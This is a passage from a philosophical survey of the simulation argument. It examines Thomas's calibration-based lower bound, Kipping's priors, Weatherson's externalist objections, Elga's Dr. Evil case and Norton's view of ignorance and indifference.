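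Calibration has a consequence that is less obvious: the odds that you are simulated must be at least as high as the expected ratio if you are unsimulated. For example, suppose that if we are unsimulated, there is a 1 percent chance of a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, and a 99 percent chance of none. The expected ratio is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 10,000. We can then compare three possibilities by giving each a weight in proportion to its probability:

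- We are unsimulated and there are no simulated people: 99.
- We are unsimulated and simulated people are the majority: 1.
- We are simulated, and simulated people are the majority: 1,000,000.

The first two weights come from the 1 percent figure. The third comes from calibration, which makes being simulated a million times as likely as being unsimulated in a world with that ratio. The weights for being unsimulated add up to 100, so the odds of being simulated are 1,000,000 to 100, or 10,000 to 1.

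The general proof has the same structure. For someone who knows only that they belong to the reference class, calibration implies that for each possible ratio r,

P(simulated, and the ratio is r) = r × P(unsimulated, and the ratio is r)

Summed over every possible r, the left side is at most the total probability of being simulated, and the right side equals the probability of being unsimulated multiplied by the expected ratio if one is unsimulated. Dividing both sides by the probability of being unsimulated gives Thomas's result.

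The result is a lower bound because the sum leaves out cases where the reference class contains simulated people but no unsimulated ones. This could happen if the simulators are nothing like us, and no number r would then describe the ratio. Including these cases can only raise the odds of being simulated.

### Is our other evidence irrelevant?

As in the smoking example, Thomas also needs the premise that the rest of our evidence makes little difference, both to the odds that we are simulated and to the expected ratio if we aren't. His description of the class already includes the apparent laws of physics, the limits of computing, human psychology and the direction of our civilisation. The remaining evidence is mostly personal detail, such as one's name and address, which doesn't seem to matter.

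The premise only has to be roughly true. If the expected ratio is 10,000 and the rest of our evidence favours being unsimulated by 100 to 1, the odds are still 100 to 1 that we are simulated.

Thomas follows Bostrom in regarding guesses about whom simulators would prefer to simulate as weak and speculative evidence. For example, someone might take their dull life as evidence that they are unsimulated, because simulators would prefer interesting people. Thomas adds that a dull person could easily live in a simulation of a whole world that somebody ran for the sake of its more interesting inhabitants.

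The choice of reference class is a more serious difficulty. If we define the class by everything you know about yourself, you have no other evidence to account for. But if you are unsimulated, even very prolific simulators are unlikely to create many people who fit that description, so the expected ratio falls. If the class instead includes most people who have ever lived, it may be easier to argue that the ratio is high, but then the fact that you live in the twenty-first century is additional evidence, and its effect is hard to assess. Thomas needs a class between these two. Externalists about evidence, who think that what we know about the world can itself be evidence, may doubt that such a class exists.

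### The same 1 percent, used in two ways

The 1 percent in the example is a credence that simulated people are the majority *if we are unsimulated*. Readers can easily confuse this with an unconditional credence of 1 percent that simulated people are the majority. Thomas does not compare the conditional and unconditional credences, but calibration requires them to differ greatly.

In the example, the possibilities in which simulated people are the majority have a combined weight of 1,000,001 out of 1,000,100. So anyone who accepts both calibration and the 1 percent conditional figure must already be about 99.99 percent confident that simulated people are the majority. Thomas is committed to that claim in this example, although he does not use it as a premise.

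Suppose we instead start with an outright credence of 1 percent that there are a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, and 99 percent that there are no simulated people. We can be simulated only in the first case, so our credence that we are simulated is about 1 percent.

| | Starting from 1% if we are unsimulated | Starting from 1% outright |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that simulated people are the majority, if we are unsimulated | 1% | about 1 in 99 million |
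| Credence that simulated people are the majority | 99.99% | 1% |
| Expected ratio, if we are unsimulated | 10,000 | about 0.01 |
| Credence that we are simulated | 99.99% | 1% |

Both columns satisfy calibration and Thomas's inequality. The mathematics does not determine which to prefer, and that choice accounts for nearly all of the difference between 1 percent and 99.99 percent.

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer Kipping (2020) combines the possibilities in which nobody runs simulations of conscious beings into one hypothesis. He gives this hypothesis and its rival, that somebody does run them, an outright prior credence of 50 percent each. He finds that the probability that we are simulated is just under 50 percent, and that it approaches 50 percent as the number of simulations grows. If we instead had 50 percent credence that somebody runs simulations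 conditional on our being unsimulated, and running them meant a million simulated people for each unsimulated one, the odds that we are simulated would be 500,000 to 1.

Ordinary evidence seems better suited to estimating the conditional figure than the outright one. When we forecast what our descendants will do, we treat the world around us as the real one and reason from what we observe in it. The outright figure also has to cover the possibility that the unsimulated world is quite different from ours, and we have no observations of such a world. Kipping gets his 50 percent from the principle of indifference, not from evidence. He applies the principle to two hypotheses about what the world is like, a use that Bostrom tries to avoid.

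But this doesn't settle the matter in Thomas's favour. Forecasters usually take it for granted that they are unsimulated, and for someone certain of that, the two figures are the same. We therefore can't tell from their forecast of 1 percent which figure to keep once calibration makes the two differ.

### Does Thomas apply his own lesson consistently?

A critic can accept calibration and still reject Thomas's conclusion. A woman who has never heard of the simulation argument might be practically certain that she is unsimulated. She gives a credence of 1 percent to our descendants creating a million simulated people for each of us, and 99 percent to their creating none. She then learns that, under calibration, she must be a million times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated in a world full of simulations. If she kept her 1 percent credence in being unsimulated in such a world, her credence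 in being simulated there would have to be a million percent, which is impossible, so she has to revise something.

Thomas in effect tells her to keep her two original credences in a 1 to 99 ratio and shrink both to make room for being simulated. But she could leave the 99 percent almost unchanged and shrink only the 1 percent. The critic says she should have learned to do this from calibration, which shows how implausible it is to be an unsimulated person in a world full of simulated ones. Thomas relies on this implausibility when he multiplies by a million, but ignores it when he leaves the 1 percent as it was.

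Thomas does not answer this objection in *Simulation Expectation*, but an earlier paper, *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021), suggests a reply. It defends a principle about objective chances, such as the 50 percent chance that a fair coin lands heads. Roughly, if you know the chances, and your evidence picks out exactly where you are in each world it leaves open, your credences should match those chances.

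Suppose our descendants will hold a fair lottery with 100 tickets, and will simulate us a million times if ticket 7 wins and never otherwise. If we are unsimulated, we are the original people whose descendants will hold the lottery, so our location is fixed and our credence that ticket 7 will win should surely be 1 percent. The woman who shrank only her 1 percent has to say that if she is unsimulated, the probability that ticket 7 will win is about 1 in 99 million. It is hard to see how she could know that about a fair lottery.

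This is a good reply, but it has a drawback. Thomas's main example in the earlier paper is the Doomsday Argument, the argument that humanity will probably die out soon, given our place in the order of human births. He supposes that extinction has a 50 percent chance of coming early, after 100 billion people have lived, and otherwise comes late, after 100 quadrillion. Someone then learns that she is the 70 billionth person. If she previously had no idea of her birth rank and thought the two outcomes equally likely, this should make her a million times as confident of early extinction as of late.

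Thomas holds that she should be at 50 percent *after* she learns her rank, because she doesn't know where she is until then. So before learning her rank, she should have been a million times as confident of late extinction. He calls this confidence "ridiculous", but is not very troubled by it, because someone who knows almost nothing about where she is in history is already in a very strange position.

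That excuse is less convincing in the case of simulations. The woman in the Doomsday example loses her extreme confidence as soon as she learns her birth rank. We never learn that we are unsimulated, so on Thomas's view 99.99 percent is the credence we should have now, in ordinary life. He faces a similar problem at the end of the paper, when he considers a universe that contains many near-duplicates of us. He accepts that our credence in such worlds should be higher than their chance. He is reassured that this doesn't change our credences about ordinary coin tosses, as long as the number of duplicates doesn't depend on how the coin lands. But with simulations, the number of people like us does depend on the outcome.

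The reply also works only for matters of chance. Thomas concedes that it seems wrong to talk about chances when we are comparing scientific theories, and much of our doubt about simulations is about which theory is true. For example, if computers cannot be conscious, they never could have been, so chance played no part.

Suppose, then, that we have a credence of 50 percent that computers can be conscious, and that if they can, a civilisation like ours has a 2 percent chance of creating a million simulated people for each unsimulated one. Multiplying these figures gives the same 1 percent as before. If we treat the 2 percent as a known chance, Thomas's reasoning applies within the half of our credence in which computers can be conscious. The expected ratio in that half is 20,000 simulated people to each unsimulated one, so we should be nearly certain that we are simulated if computers can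 be conscious, and our overall credence that we are simulated should be just under 50 percent. How confident we should be therefore depends on how much of our doubt is about chance events and how much is about facts that were never a matter of chance, such as whether computers can be conscious.

Thomas might object to this division. He suggests that even when chances are not involved, we usually take our own location for granted when we judge what is plausible. If we did so in our judgement about conscious computers, the 50 percent would be a conditional figure too, and the odds would return to 10,000 to 1. But he only suggests this about some judgements, and the critic need not agree that it applies to this one.

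### Would finding simulations change the odds?

Thomas accepts that discovering a laboratory running huge numbers of simulations could raise the odds that we are simulated, but denies that it has to. Many people, including Bostrom, think we should become confident that we are simulated if we made such a discovery, or were about to run such simulations ourselves. Kipping also finds that if humanity starts producing them, we are very probably in one.

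By Bayes' rule, the discovery raises the odds that we are simulated only if simulated people are more likely to make it than unsimulated people. Thomas, drawing on work by the philosopher Peter Lewis, points out that most simulated worlds may contain no simulations. For example, the unsimulated world might create 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more that contain no simulations. Only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds would then contain simulations, whereas the unsimulated world certainly would.

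The effect of the discovery depends on the same choice of starting point. Assume that all these worlds have equal populations, and that everyone in a world with simulations knows about them. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 1 percent in this arrangement *if we are unsimulated*, and 99 percent in there being no simulations. Their expected ratio is 101, so their odds that we are simulated are 101 to 1. After the discovery, the odds are almost unchanged, at 100 to 1. Someone who starts with an *outright* credence of 1 percent in the arrangement has initial odds of about 1 to 99. The discovery rules out there being no simulations, so this person's odds also become 100 to 1.

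Kipping and Thomas therefore each reach the result one would expect from their starting points. Someone already confident of being simulated would learn little from laboratory experiments.

All this assumes that we know what the laboratory is doing. Thomas notes that we might know only that it *appears* to be running simulations, since we see the machines and not the minds inside them. He sees no reason why this appearance should be much more likely if we are simulated than if we are not. The discovery also wouldn't suggest that we live in the simulations we found, because those run inside our world.

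His own argument doesn't give an easy answer either. If we keep the original reference class, the discovery may raise the expected ratio. But the discovery is also new evidence that could bear on whether we are simulated, so we can no longer assume that our other evidence is irrelevant. If we narrow the class to people who have made such a discovery, the ratio may be no higher than in the original class.

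### Tiny chances of enormous numbers

Because Thomas uses an average, a very improbable possibility can determine the result if it involves enough people. On the figures given earlier, a single planet-sized computer could run about two million ancestor simulations a year, or two trillion in a million years. Suppose we think that, if we are unsimulated, the chance that anyone will ever run two trillion simulations is one in a billion, and that otherwise there will be none. The expected ratio is still 2,000, so we should be 2,000 times as confident that we are simulated as that we aren't.

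Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomically large reward in return. You don't believe him, but if the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet on average. Most people suspect a mistake in this reasoning before they can say what it is.

Thomas's argument makes strong evidence against simulations almost useless. We might have excellent reasons to think that computers can't be conscious, that simulations are too expensive and that our descendants will ban them. But as long as there is some small probability that we are wrong about all of this, a large enough number of simulations will make up for how small it is. Thomas stresses that the actual numbers matter, and that the probability must not be too small. If the chance in the last example were one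 in ten trillion, the expected ratio would be only 0.2, and the argument would no longer show that we are probably simulated. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether this chance or the original one is closer to the truth.

Starting from an outright credence avoids the problem, because our credence that we are simulated can't be higher than our credence that simulated people exist. If our credence that they exist is one in a billion, our credence that we are simulated can't exceed that, however many simulations there would be. This is a considerable advantage, though people who start this way still have to explain their odd predictions about the fair lottery.

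The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people can also be infinite. Suppose that if we are unsimulated, there is a 1/2 chance of two simulated people for each unsimulated one, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected ratio, so the sum is infinite, and calibration would require us to give zero credence to being unsimulated. A firm physical limit on computation would prevent this, but we would have to be certain, or very nearly so, that there is one.

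Thomas explicitly assumes that the number of people in the reference class is finite. An infinite universe might contain infinitely many simulated and infinitely many unsimulated people on planets like ours, and then there would be no single ratio between them. We could list them with a million simulated people after each unsimulated one, or the reverse, and either list would eventually include everybody. Thomas says reasoning from frequencies faces serious problems in such a universe, and he does not try to solve them. Cosmologists have not ruled out an infinite universe, so his argument applies only to the part of our credence that we give to a finite one.

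## The view that our evidence already favours being unsimulated

Bostrom's and Thomas's arguments both require our evidence to be roughly as likely for simulated people as for unsimulated ones. Some philosophers deny that it is. On their view, a woman could know that most people with experiences like hers are simulated and still rationally believe that she isn't.

Suppose she seems to see a table. If she is unsimulated, she does see a table in front of her. A simulated person with the same experience sees no table, because there isn't one. So the woman has evidence about her surroundings that simulated people lack, and she should rely on it rather than on a statistic, as we do all the time. Brian Weatherson, the main defender of this view, gives an example in a blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004). If we knew that 99.999 percent of conscious beings felt cold, someone who felt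 warm would not start to doubt that they felt warm.

### Four readings of the indifference principle

In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Weatherson accepts that simulated people will probably far outnumber unsimulated ones. He objects only to the bland indifference principle, which he treats as one instance of the general rule that if a fraction x of people have some property, your credence that you have it should be x. Bostrom doesn't state this rule, but he defends his principle with other instances of it, such as the undetected DNA sequence. Weatherson looks for a reading of the rule that is both true and strong enough to support Bostrom's principle. He tests each reading on Rat, who is like us except that she is perfectly rational.

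On the first reading, the rule applies to every property and to Rat's present credences. This is clearly false, because Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be quite sure that she likes them.

The second reading covers only properties that Rat doesn't know whether she has. To refute it, Weatherson invents a property based on an experience Rat had last night, when she stubbed her toe while rocking in a chair, drinking vodka, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings and thinking about Bostrom's argument. She is almost certain that nobody else has had an experience quite like it. Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if they are unsimulated and have had this experience, or simulated and have not.

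| | Had the experience | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | simulated, not a suman | simulated and a suman |
| Unsimulated | a suman, not simulated | neither |

Suppose Rat knows that more than 90 percent of people are simulated. Since hardly anyone has had the experience, the fraction of people who are sumans must be nearly as large, and above 85 percent. Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman. The rule therefore applies to both properties. She should have a credence above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman.

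Her credence that she lacks at least one of these properties must then be below 0.1 + 0.15, or 0.25. But the table shows that anyone who had the experience lacks exactly one of them. So Rat's credence that she stubbed her toe in that way must be below 0.25, although she knows that she did. The second reading is therefore false too.

One might reply that Rat does know something relevant to whether she is a suman, namely that if she is one, she is an unsimulated one. The third reading therefore excludes any property that Rat knows she has in some more specific form if she has it at all. This excludes being a suman, but it also excludes being simulated, because Rat knows that if she is simulated, she is a simulated person who had the experience. She then cannot use the rule to conclude anything about simulations.

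Weatherson thinks any purely formal restriction will have this problem. We defined "suman" in terms of "simulated", but we could equally take "suman" as basic and define "simulated" in terms of it. He compares this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, and the logical form of the two words doesn't explain why we should expect the next one to be green.

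On the fourth reading, before Rat has any evidence, her credence that she is simulated should match the fraction of people who are. Weatherson doesn't find this unreasonable. But to conclude anything about her current credence, Bostrom must also assume that all the evidence she has gained since then is irrelevant to whether she is simulated, and Weatherson sees no good reason to believe this.

### Does Rat's evidence make a difference?

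Pieces of evidence that are irrelevant individually can be decisive together. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and we want to know whether they landed the same way up. Learning how just one of them landed doesn't help, but learning how both landed settles the question. So even if each of Rat's experiences is irrelevant on its own to whether she is simulated, all of them together might be relevant.

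Weatherson mainly objects that Bostrom's premise seems to rest on a simple fallacy. We have no reason to think that Rat's odd evening is more likely for an unsimulated person than for a simulated one, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to think it is *equally* likely for both, as the premise requires. The same inference would show that the evening is irrelevant to whether she is a suman. Yet if she stays more than 90 percent confident that she is simulated, remembering the evening must reduce her credence that she is a suman from above 85 percent to below 10 percent.

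The distinction is sound, but Bostrom can appeal to more than a lack of reasons. Ancestor simulations reproduce human history in detail, so odd evenings should be about as common per person inside them as outside. If so, about nine in ten of the people who have such evenings are simulated, and about one in ten are sumans. This explains why the evening matters to one question and not to the other, and the explanation doesn't depend on which word we take as basic. The rates only have to match roughly, because small differences between them would still leave most of the people who have such evenings simulated.

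### Seeing a table

This answer assumes that Rat's evidence consists of her experiences. According to externalism about evidence, two people with identical experiences can have different evidence, because evidence depends partly on the world around them. Weatherson cites the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that seeing a dagger provides different evidence from hallucinating one. The person who hallucinates may not realise that her evidence is different, but this counts against externalism only if people always know what their evidence is, which Weatherson thinks implausible.

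He also mentions a version based on W. V. Quine's idea that evidence consists of the stimulation of our sense organs. Simulated people have no eyes, so they cannot have the evidence that something is stimulating their eyes.

If either view is right, the number of simulated people makes no difference. Suppose the odds that Rat is simulated are 999 to 1 before she takes her perceptions into account. Suppose also that her evidence is that she sees a real table, and that simulated people never see one. The likelihood of that evidence is then zero if she is simulated, so Bayes' rule multiplies 999 by zero, and she should be certain that she is unsimulated.

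This seems too easy, because simulated people would reason in the same way and be wrong. Weatherson replies in *Philosophy in the Newspapers* that a person in a good position can tell that she is in it, even if a person in a bad position can't tell that she isn't. After four martinis, he can't tell that he is less able to walk down steep steps than he was after two, but after two he may still have been able to tell that he was safe. In a more extreme case, a person can tell that she isn't a rock, even though a rock can't tell that it isn't a person. So unsimulated people may be able to detect their situation although simulated people can't detect theirs.

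Chalmers could deny that simulated and unsimulated people have different evidence. He believes that people in a simulation see real tables, which are made of computational processes. If he is right, seeing a table is not evidence of being unsimulated. He doesn't rely on this view in *Online Appendices for Reality+* because his opponents may reject it.

Even without externalism, one can claim that our evidence favours being unsimulated. *A Puzzle about Further Facts* (2018) cites an argument by Markosian that all our evidence supports a real external world, and that a major glitch would be evidence against it. If glitches are more common in simulations, their absence is evidence that we are unsimulated, but only weak evidence if simulators can correct mistakes and edit memories, as Bostrom supposes.

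### The Moorean reply

The philosopher G. E. Moore claimed to prove that the external world exists by holding up his hands. He thought he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise a sceptic could use to deny it. A Moorean similarly argues that the simulation argument must have a false premise, because its conclusion, that we are probably simulated, is less credible than its denial. A Moorean who knows that most people like her are simulated can't reject that premise, so she has to reject the indifference principle.

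Weatherson comes close to this view in the comments below his blog post. He says he is entitled to take as a premise the fact that we are material beings. That premise would beg the question against a sceptic who doubts everything, but Bostrom starts from ordinary beliefs about the world and tries to overturn one of them. Weatherson thinks he can keep that belief until someone shows him it is false.

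The Moorean is right that we can reason from the falsity of a valid argument's conclusion to the falsity of at least one premise. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the conclusion is false can't have more than 1 percent credence that all the premises are true. But this doesn't determine which beliefs to revise. Moore's reply is most convincing when the opposing premises are abstract and give no particular reason to distrust one's eyes. But the woman in this case has learned that most people who seem to see a table, and are just as sure of it as she is, are simulated.

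### Bostrom's reply and Chalmers's zebras

Bostrom responded in *The Simulation Argument: Reply to Weatherson* (2005), which discusses externalism, grue-like predicates and how his argument differs from traditional brain-in-a-vat arguments. According to the summary on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, Weatherson misinterprets the indifference principle, gives no sound argument against the correct interpretation, and doesn't address the arguments Bostrom gave for it.

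Bostrom's original wording supports the first charge, because he required indifference only "when you have no information about which of these observers you are". Rat has information about whether she is a suman, because she remembers her evening. Weatherson's third reading shows that it is hard to turn "no information" into a formal rule, but Goodman's puzzle raises the same difficulty for every prediction from past cases, and we still make such predictions.

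Weatherson also argues from Goodman's puzzle that evidence should affect natural hypotheses more readily than contrived ones, whereas on Bostrom's view the evening affects only the contrived one. But not all evidence affects a natural hypothesis. The hypothesis that a coin landed heads this morning is perfectly natural, and Rat's toe has no bearing on it.

One argument Weatherson didn't address is that our credence in being simulated should approach certainty as the fraction of people with our experiences who are simulated approaches 100 percent. *Against Self-Location* answers a mirror image of this argument, which starts from certainty that nobody with our experiences is simulated. We could be certain of that only if we were certain that such experiences are incompatible with being simulated. This is a belief about experiences, not about which observer we are, so it doesn't oblige us to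 be nearly certain that we are unsimulated when a few people with our experiences are simulated.

Chalmers gives the most direct answer to externalism. Suppose a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just unknowingly received a drug that makes them hallucinate a normal-looking environment. You seem to see a cat, and in fact you didn't receive the drug and the cat is real. An externalist could say that the cat is part of your evidence, so you should be very confident that you see it. Chalmers thinks this is clearly wrong and that you should be only 50 percent confident.

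Similarly, suppose you know that nine in ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms that look exactly like real ones. Even if you are looking at a real zebra, you should be 90 percent confident it is a hologram. The same is true if the holograms are concentrated in nine countries out of ten and you have no sign that your country is special. Chalmers then replaces the countries with worlds. If all the apparent tables in nine worlds out of ten are simulated, you should be 90 percent confident that yours is too.

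Externalists can accept all this. Chalmers points out that most of them already allow other evidence to defeat perceptual evidence, that is, to remove the support it would otherwise give. Knowing about the holograms removes the support that the zebra would provide. In the same way, knowing that most people like you are simulated removes the support that the table would provide, even if the table is part of your evidence.

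He finds one exception in the work of Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who argues that people can keep their knowledge despite such defeaters. On her view, someone who sees a real zebra might still know that it is a zebra after learning about the holograms, but would be unreasonable to believe it. If the same holds for simulations, we might know that we are unsimulated, but that wouldn't make it reasonable to believe so.

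The externalist gains little by resisting the move from countries to worlds on the grounds that a visitor to a country full of holograms can still trust almost everything else she sees. If a 90 percent chance of one false zebra is enough to defeat perception, it is hard to see why a 90 percent chance that everything is simulated would not be. The drug case also involves a person's whole environment, and 50 percent still seems right there.

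### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Chalmers's cases show that statistics can outweigh perception, but not that we must always give equal credence to being either of two people with the same experiences. Adam Elga tries to prove the claim about equal credence in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004).

Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. It says that the Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and that the duplicate's experiences are indistinguishable from his at every moment. The Force will torture the duplicate, who is reading the same message, if the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender.

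Elga uses the case of O'Leary to argue that Dr. Evil should not simply trust his memories of being Dr. Evil. O'Leary is locked in the boot of his car and knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first time. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier awakening, but that is no reason to think it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

To get from uncertainty to equal credence, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads, and the result doesn't affect the duplication. Al wakes up and doesn't know which of the two people he is. Elga makes three claims:

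1. Al's credence in heads should be 10 percent.
2. His credence in heads if he is Al should also be 10 percent.
3. So should his credence in heads if *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The second and third claims imply that "tails, and I am Al" is as probable as "tails, and I am the duplicate". Since tails has a probability of 90 percent, each gets 45 percent. The second claim then gives 5 percent to "heads, and I am Al", and the first leaves 5 percent for "heads, and I am the duplicate". So Al's credence that he is Al should be 50 percent.

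Elga defends the third claim by changing the story so that only one person wakes, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. The other goes into a coma. Whoever wakes knows that one of the two combinations in the third claim is true. Before Al fell asleep, his credence in heads was 10 percent. Elga argues that waking gives no evidence about the coin, because somebody was going to wake with these experiences in any case.

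*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) objects that this reasoning is circular. Suppose Al is 90 percent confident that he is the original. Then "heads, and I am Al" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, also 9 percent. If he learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads should rise to 50 percent. It stays at 10 percent only if he was already indifferent about who he was. The paper still considers equal credence very reasonable when nothing favours either person, but denies that Elga has derived it.

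Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also rejects the coma step. When Al wakes he sees colours, feels aches and has stray thoughts, and he doesn't know that these are equally likely for him and for the duplicate. Weatherson compares Al to Jane, whose friend Mack rolls a die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows the die had a 1 in 6 chance of landing 2, but then she hears that Mack has won. The die landed 2 only if horse 2 won, and she knows nothing about the horses, so she may no longer be entitled to a definite probability of 1 in 6. Weatherson thinks Al's 10 percent becomes indefinite in the same way. This would defeat Elga's proof without making it reasonable for Al to be confident that he is the original.

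Weatherson's other objection is that indifference can violate countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. Suppose Dr. Evil creates infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and gives them hidden serial numbers. Indifference requires her to give every number the same credence, which has to be zero, because any larger credence would eventually add up to more than 1. Her credences then add up to zero, even though she is certain that she has some number.

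Even if Elga is right, his principle covers only people whose experiences are indistinguishable. Bostrom also applies indifference to people with different experiences, so he still has to show that the differences don't matter. Elga explains why simulations might be more troubling than an ordinary deceiving demon. He thinks we may reasonably start with a bias against theories on which the world is nothing like we believe. But he allows no such bias when we accept that the world contains many people with our experiences and ask only which of them we are.

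### A principle that externalists can accept

David Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), defends a version that applies to any two people in the same world, as long as your evidence is compatible with being either. He doesn't say what evidence is. If seeing your hands is part of your evidence and a brain in a vat has no hands, you need not give any credence to being that brain. Builes thus avoids Weatherson's externalist objection, but his principle no longer gives people a reason to think they might be simulated if their evidence rules that out. For the problem about Morgan, he offers a fallback that applies only to finite numbers of people.

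His argument for indifference is that people who violate it disagree in a strange way. Suppose that either you or a duplicate of you is about to be tortured. If you are each confident of being safe, you each think the other will probably be tortured, even though you both have the same evidence. If you are both indifferent, you agree that the risk is equal.

Builes also thinks the principle's consequences depend on what exists. Presentists believe that only present things are real, while eternalists believe that past and future things are equally real. Suppose we learned that the far future will contain countless brains in vats with our experiences, and we had no external evidence to rule out being one of them. An eternalist would have to be indifferent between being any of these brains and being an ordinary person. A presentist would not, because under presentism the brains and the ordinary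 person never exist in the same reality. The same should apply to people our descendants will simulate, so one's credence in being simulated would depend on the philosophy of time.

### Permitted, required or ruled out?

*Are You a Sim?* concludes only that we are permitted to have a high credence in being unsimulated. Weatherson reasons that such confidence violates no norm if there is no good argument against it. His externalism suggests the stronger conclusion that if our evidence entails that we are unsimulated, confidence is required, at least for people who really are unsimulated. Chalmers thinks confidence is not permitted once we know that most people like us are simulated, unless we find some special reason to favour being unsimulated.

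A fourth approach treats our confidence that we are unsimulated as a bias in our priors. In the draft *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine a rule that assigns less prior credence to being a deceived person than to being an undeceived person in the same world. They point out that many answers to scepticism explain only why I may trust myself. For example, I can't inquire into anything while assuming that I am deceived, but I can inquire while assuming that other people are.

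Indifference means treating oneself as equally likely to be anyone with experiences like one's own. Someone who does this can be sure that she is undeceived only if she is sure that nearly all of those people are undeceived too. Suppose engineers seem close to being able to give such experiences to large numbers of people in vats. If she is still sure that she is undeceived, she has to predict that the technology will fail or that humanity will end first. It is odd for an argument against scepticism to support a prediction like this.

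The bias also has odd results. Suppose an undeceived woman is the only person alive on Monday. After her death, a fair coin decides whether Tuesday's only inhabitant is deceived (heads) or undeceived (tails). Suppose we give each deceived person a tenth of the prior credence of an undeceived one, and divide the probability of each outcome among the people in it in that proportion. Monday's woman then gets 10/11 of the probability of heads but only half that of tails. If she learns that it is Monday, this rule makes her about 65 percent confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. Dogramaci and colleagues describe another rule that keeps her at 50 percent, but it makes her own existence evidence about how many people there are and how many of them are deceived.

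It is also unclear who counts as deceived. A woman who turns on a red light and sees a white wall look red is not deceived in the relevant sense, because she knows the light is making it look red. It would be circular to define people as deceived when the beliefs that are rational for them are inaccurate, because the bias was supposed to help determine which beliefs are rational. And if Chalmers is right that simulated people see real tables, most of their everyday beliefs are true and the bias may not apply to them.

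Even if our evidence favours being unsimulated, a large enough majority of simulated people will outweigh a bias of any fixed strength. If we give each simulated person a hundred-thousandth of the credence we give each unsimulated person, the probability of being simulated is about 1 percent when the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 999 to 1, but 91 percent when it is a million to 1. No majority is large enough for externalists who assign their evidence zero likelihood if they are simulated, but they have to explain why the person in Chalmers's drug case shouldn't be certain that she sees a cat.

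## The view that ignorance does not justify a definite probability

People who think their experiences reveal nothing about whether they are simulated usually still assign a probability to it, such as 99.99 percent or a third. Some philosophers agree that we are ignorant but deny that this justifies any definite probability. They think that someone with no relevant evidence has no more reason to choose 50 percent than 5 percent, so an argument that derives definite odds from ignorance must rely on an additional assumption.

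On their view, it adds the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal credence when nothing favours one over another. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace relied on this rule, and the economist John Maynard Keynes named it but had doubts about it. The rule works well in simple cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you have no idea which, a credence of 1/3 in each seems right.

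### Cubes of unknown size

The principle can give conflicting probabilities when the possibilities can be listed in several ways. Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, published paradoxes of this kind in the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates them with a cube factory, an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

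Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides up to one foot long, and we know nothing else about them. How confident should we be that the next cube's side is no longer than half a foot? We have no reason to favour the lower half of the range of lengths over the upper half, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But the volumes range up to one cubic foot, and a cube with a half-foot side has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot. We have no reason to favour any eighth of the range of volumes over the other seven, so the answer also seems to be 1/8. The same reasoning about the area of a face gives 1/4. At most one of these answers can be right, and we don't know enough about the factory to tell which.

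The same thing can happen with a short list. In an example from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. If we treat the three options as equally likely, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3. If we instead list the options as France and the British Isles, it is 1/2.

In one case, physicists had to discover by experiment which list of possibilities to treat as equally likely. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If we list which particle is in which state, there are four arrangements, so the probability that both are in the first state is 1/4. If we list only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements and the probability is 1/3. If two particles can never share a state, the probability is zero. Photons follow the second rule, electrons follow the third, and no known particle follows the first,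 although it looks like the most natural of the three.

### Norton: ignorance is not a probability

Most philosophers conclude from these paradoxes that the principle of indifference is faulty. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, instead thinks the principle is close to a platitude, since we should believe two things equally if we have no reason to prefer either. He argues that the contradictions arise only because we also assume that degrees of belief are probabilities, which must be additive.

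In Keynes's traveller example, if we are indifferent among the three countries, Ireland has as much support as France. If we are also indifferent between France and the British Isles, France has as much support as "Ireland or Great Britain". So Ireland alone has as much support as "Ireland or Great Britain". If support were a probability, Great Britain would have to get zero, and so would the other two countries, because all three have equal support. Norton accepts the equality between Ireland and "Ireland or Great Britain". He thinks that in complete ignorance, every claim our evidence leaves open has the same degree of support, which he writes as *I*. This includes the denial of each claim, because someone who knows nothing about a claim knows nothing about its denial either.

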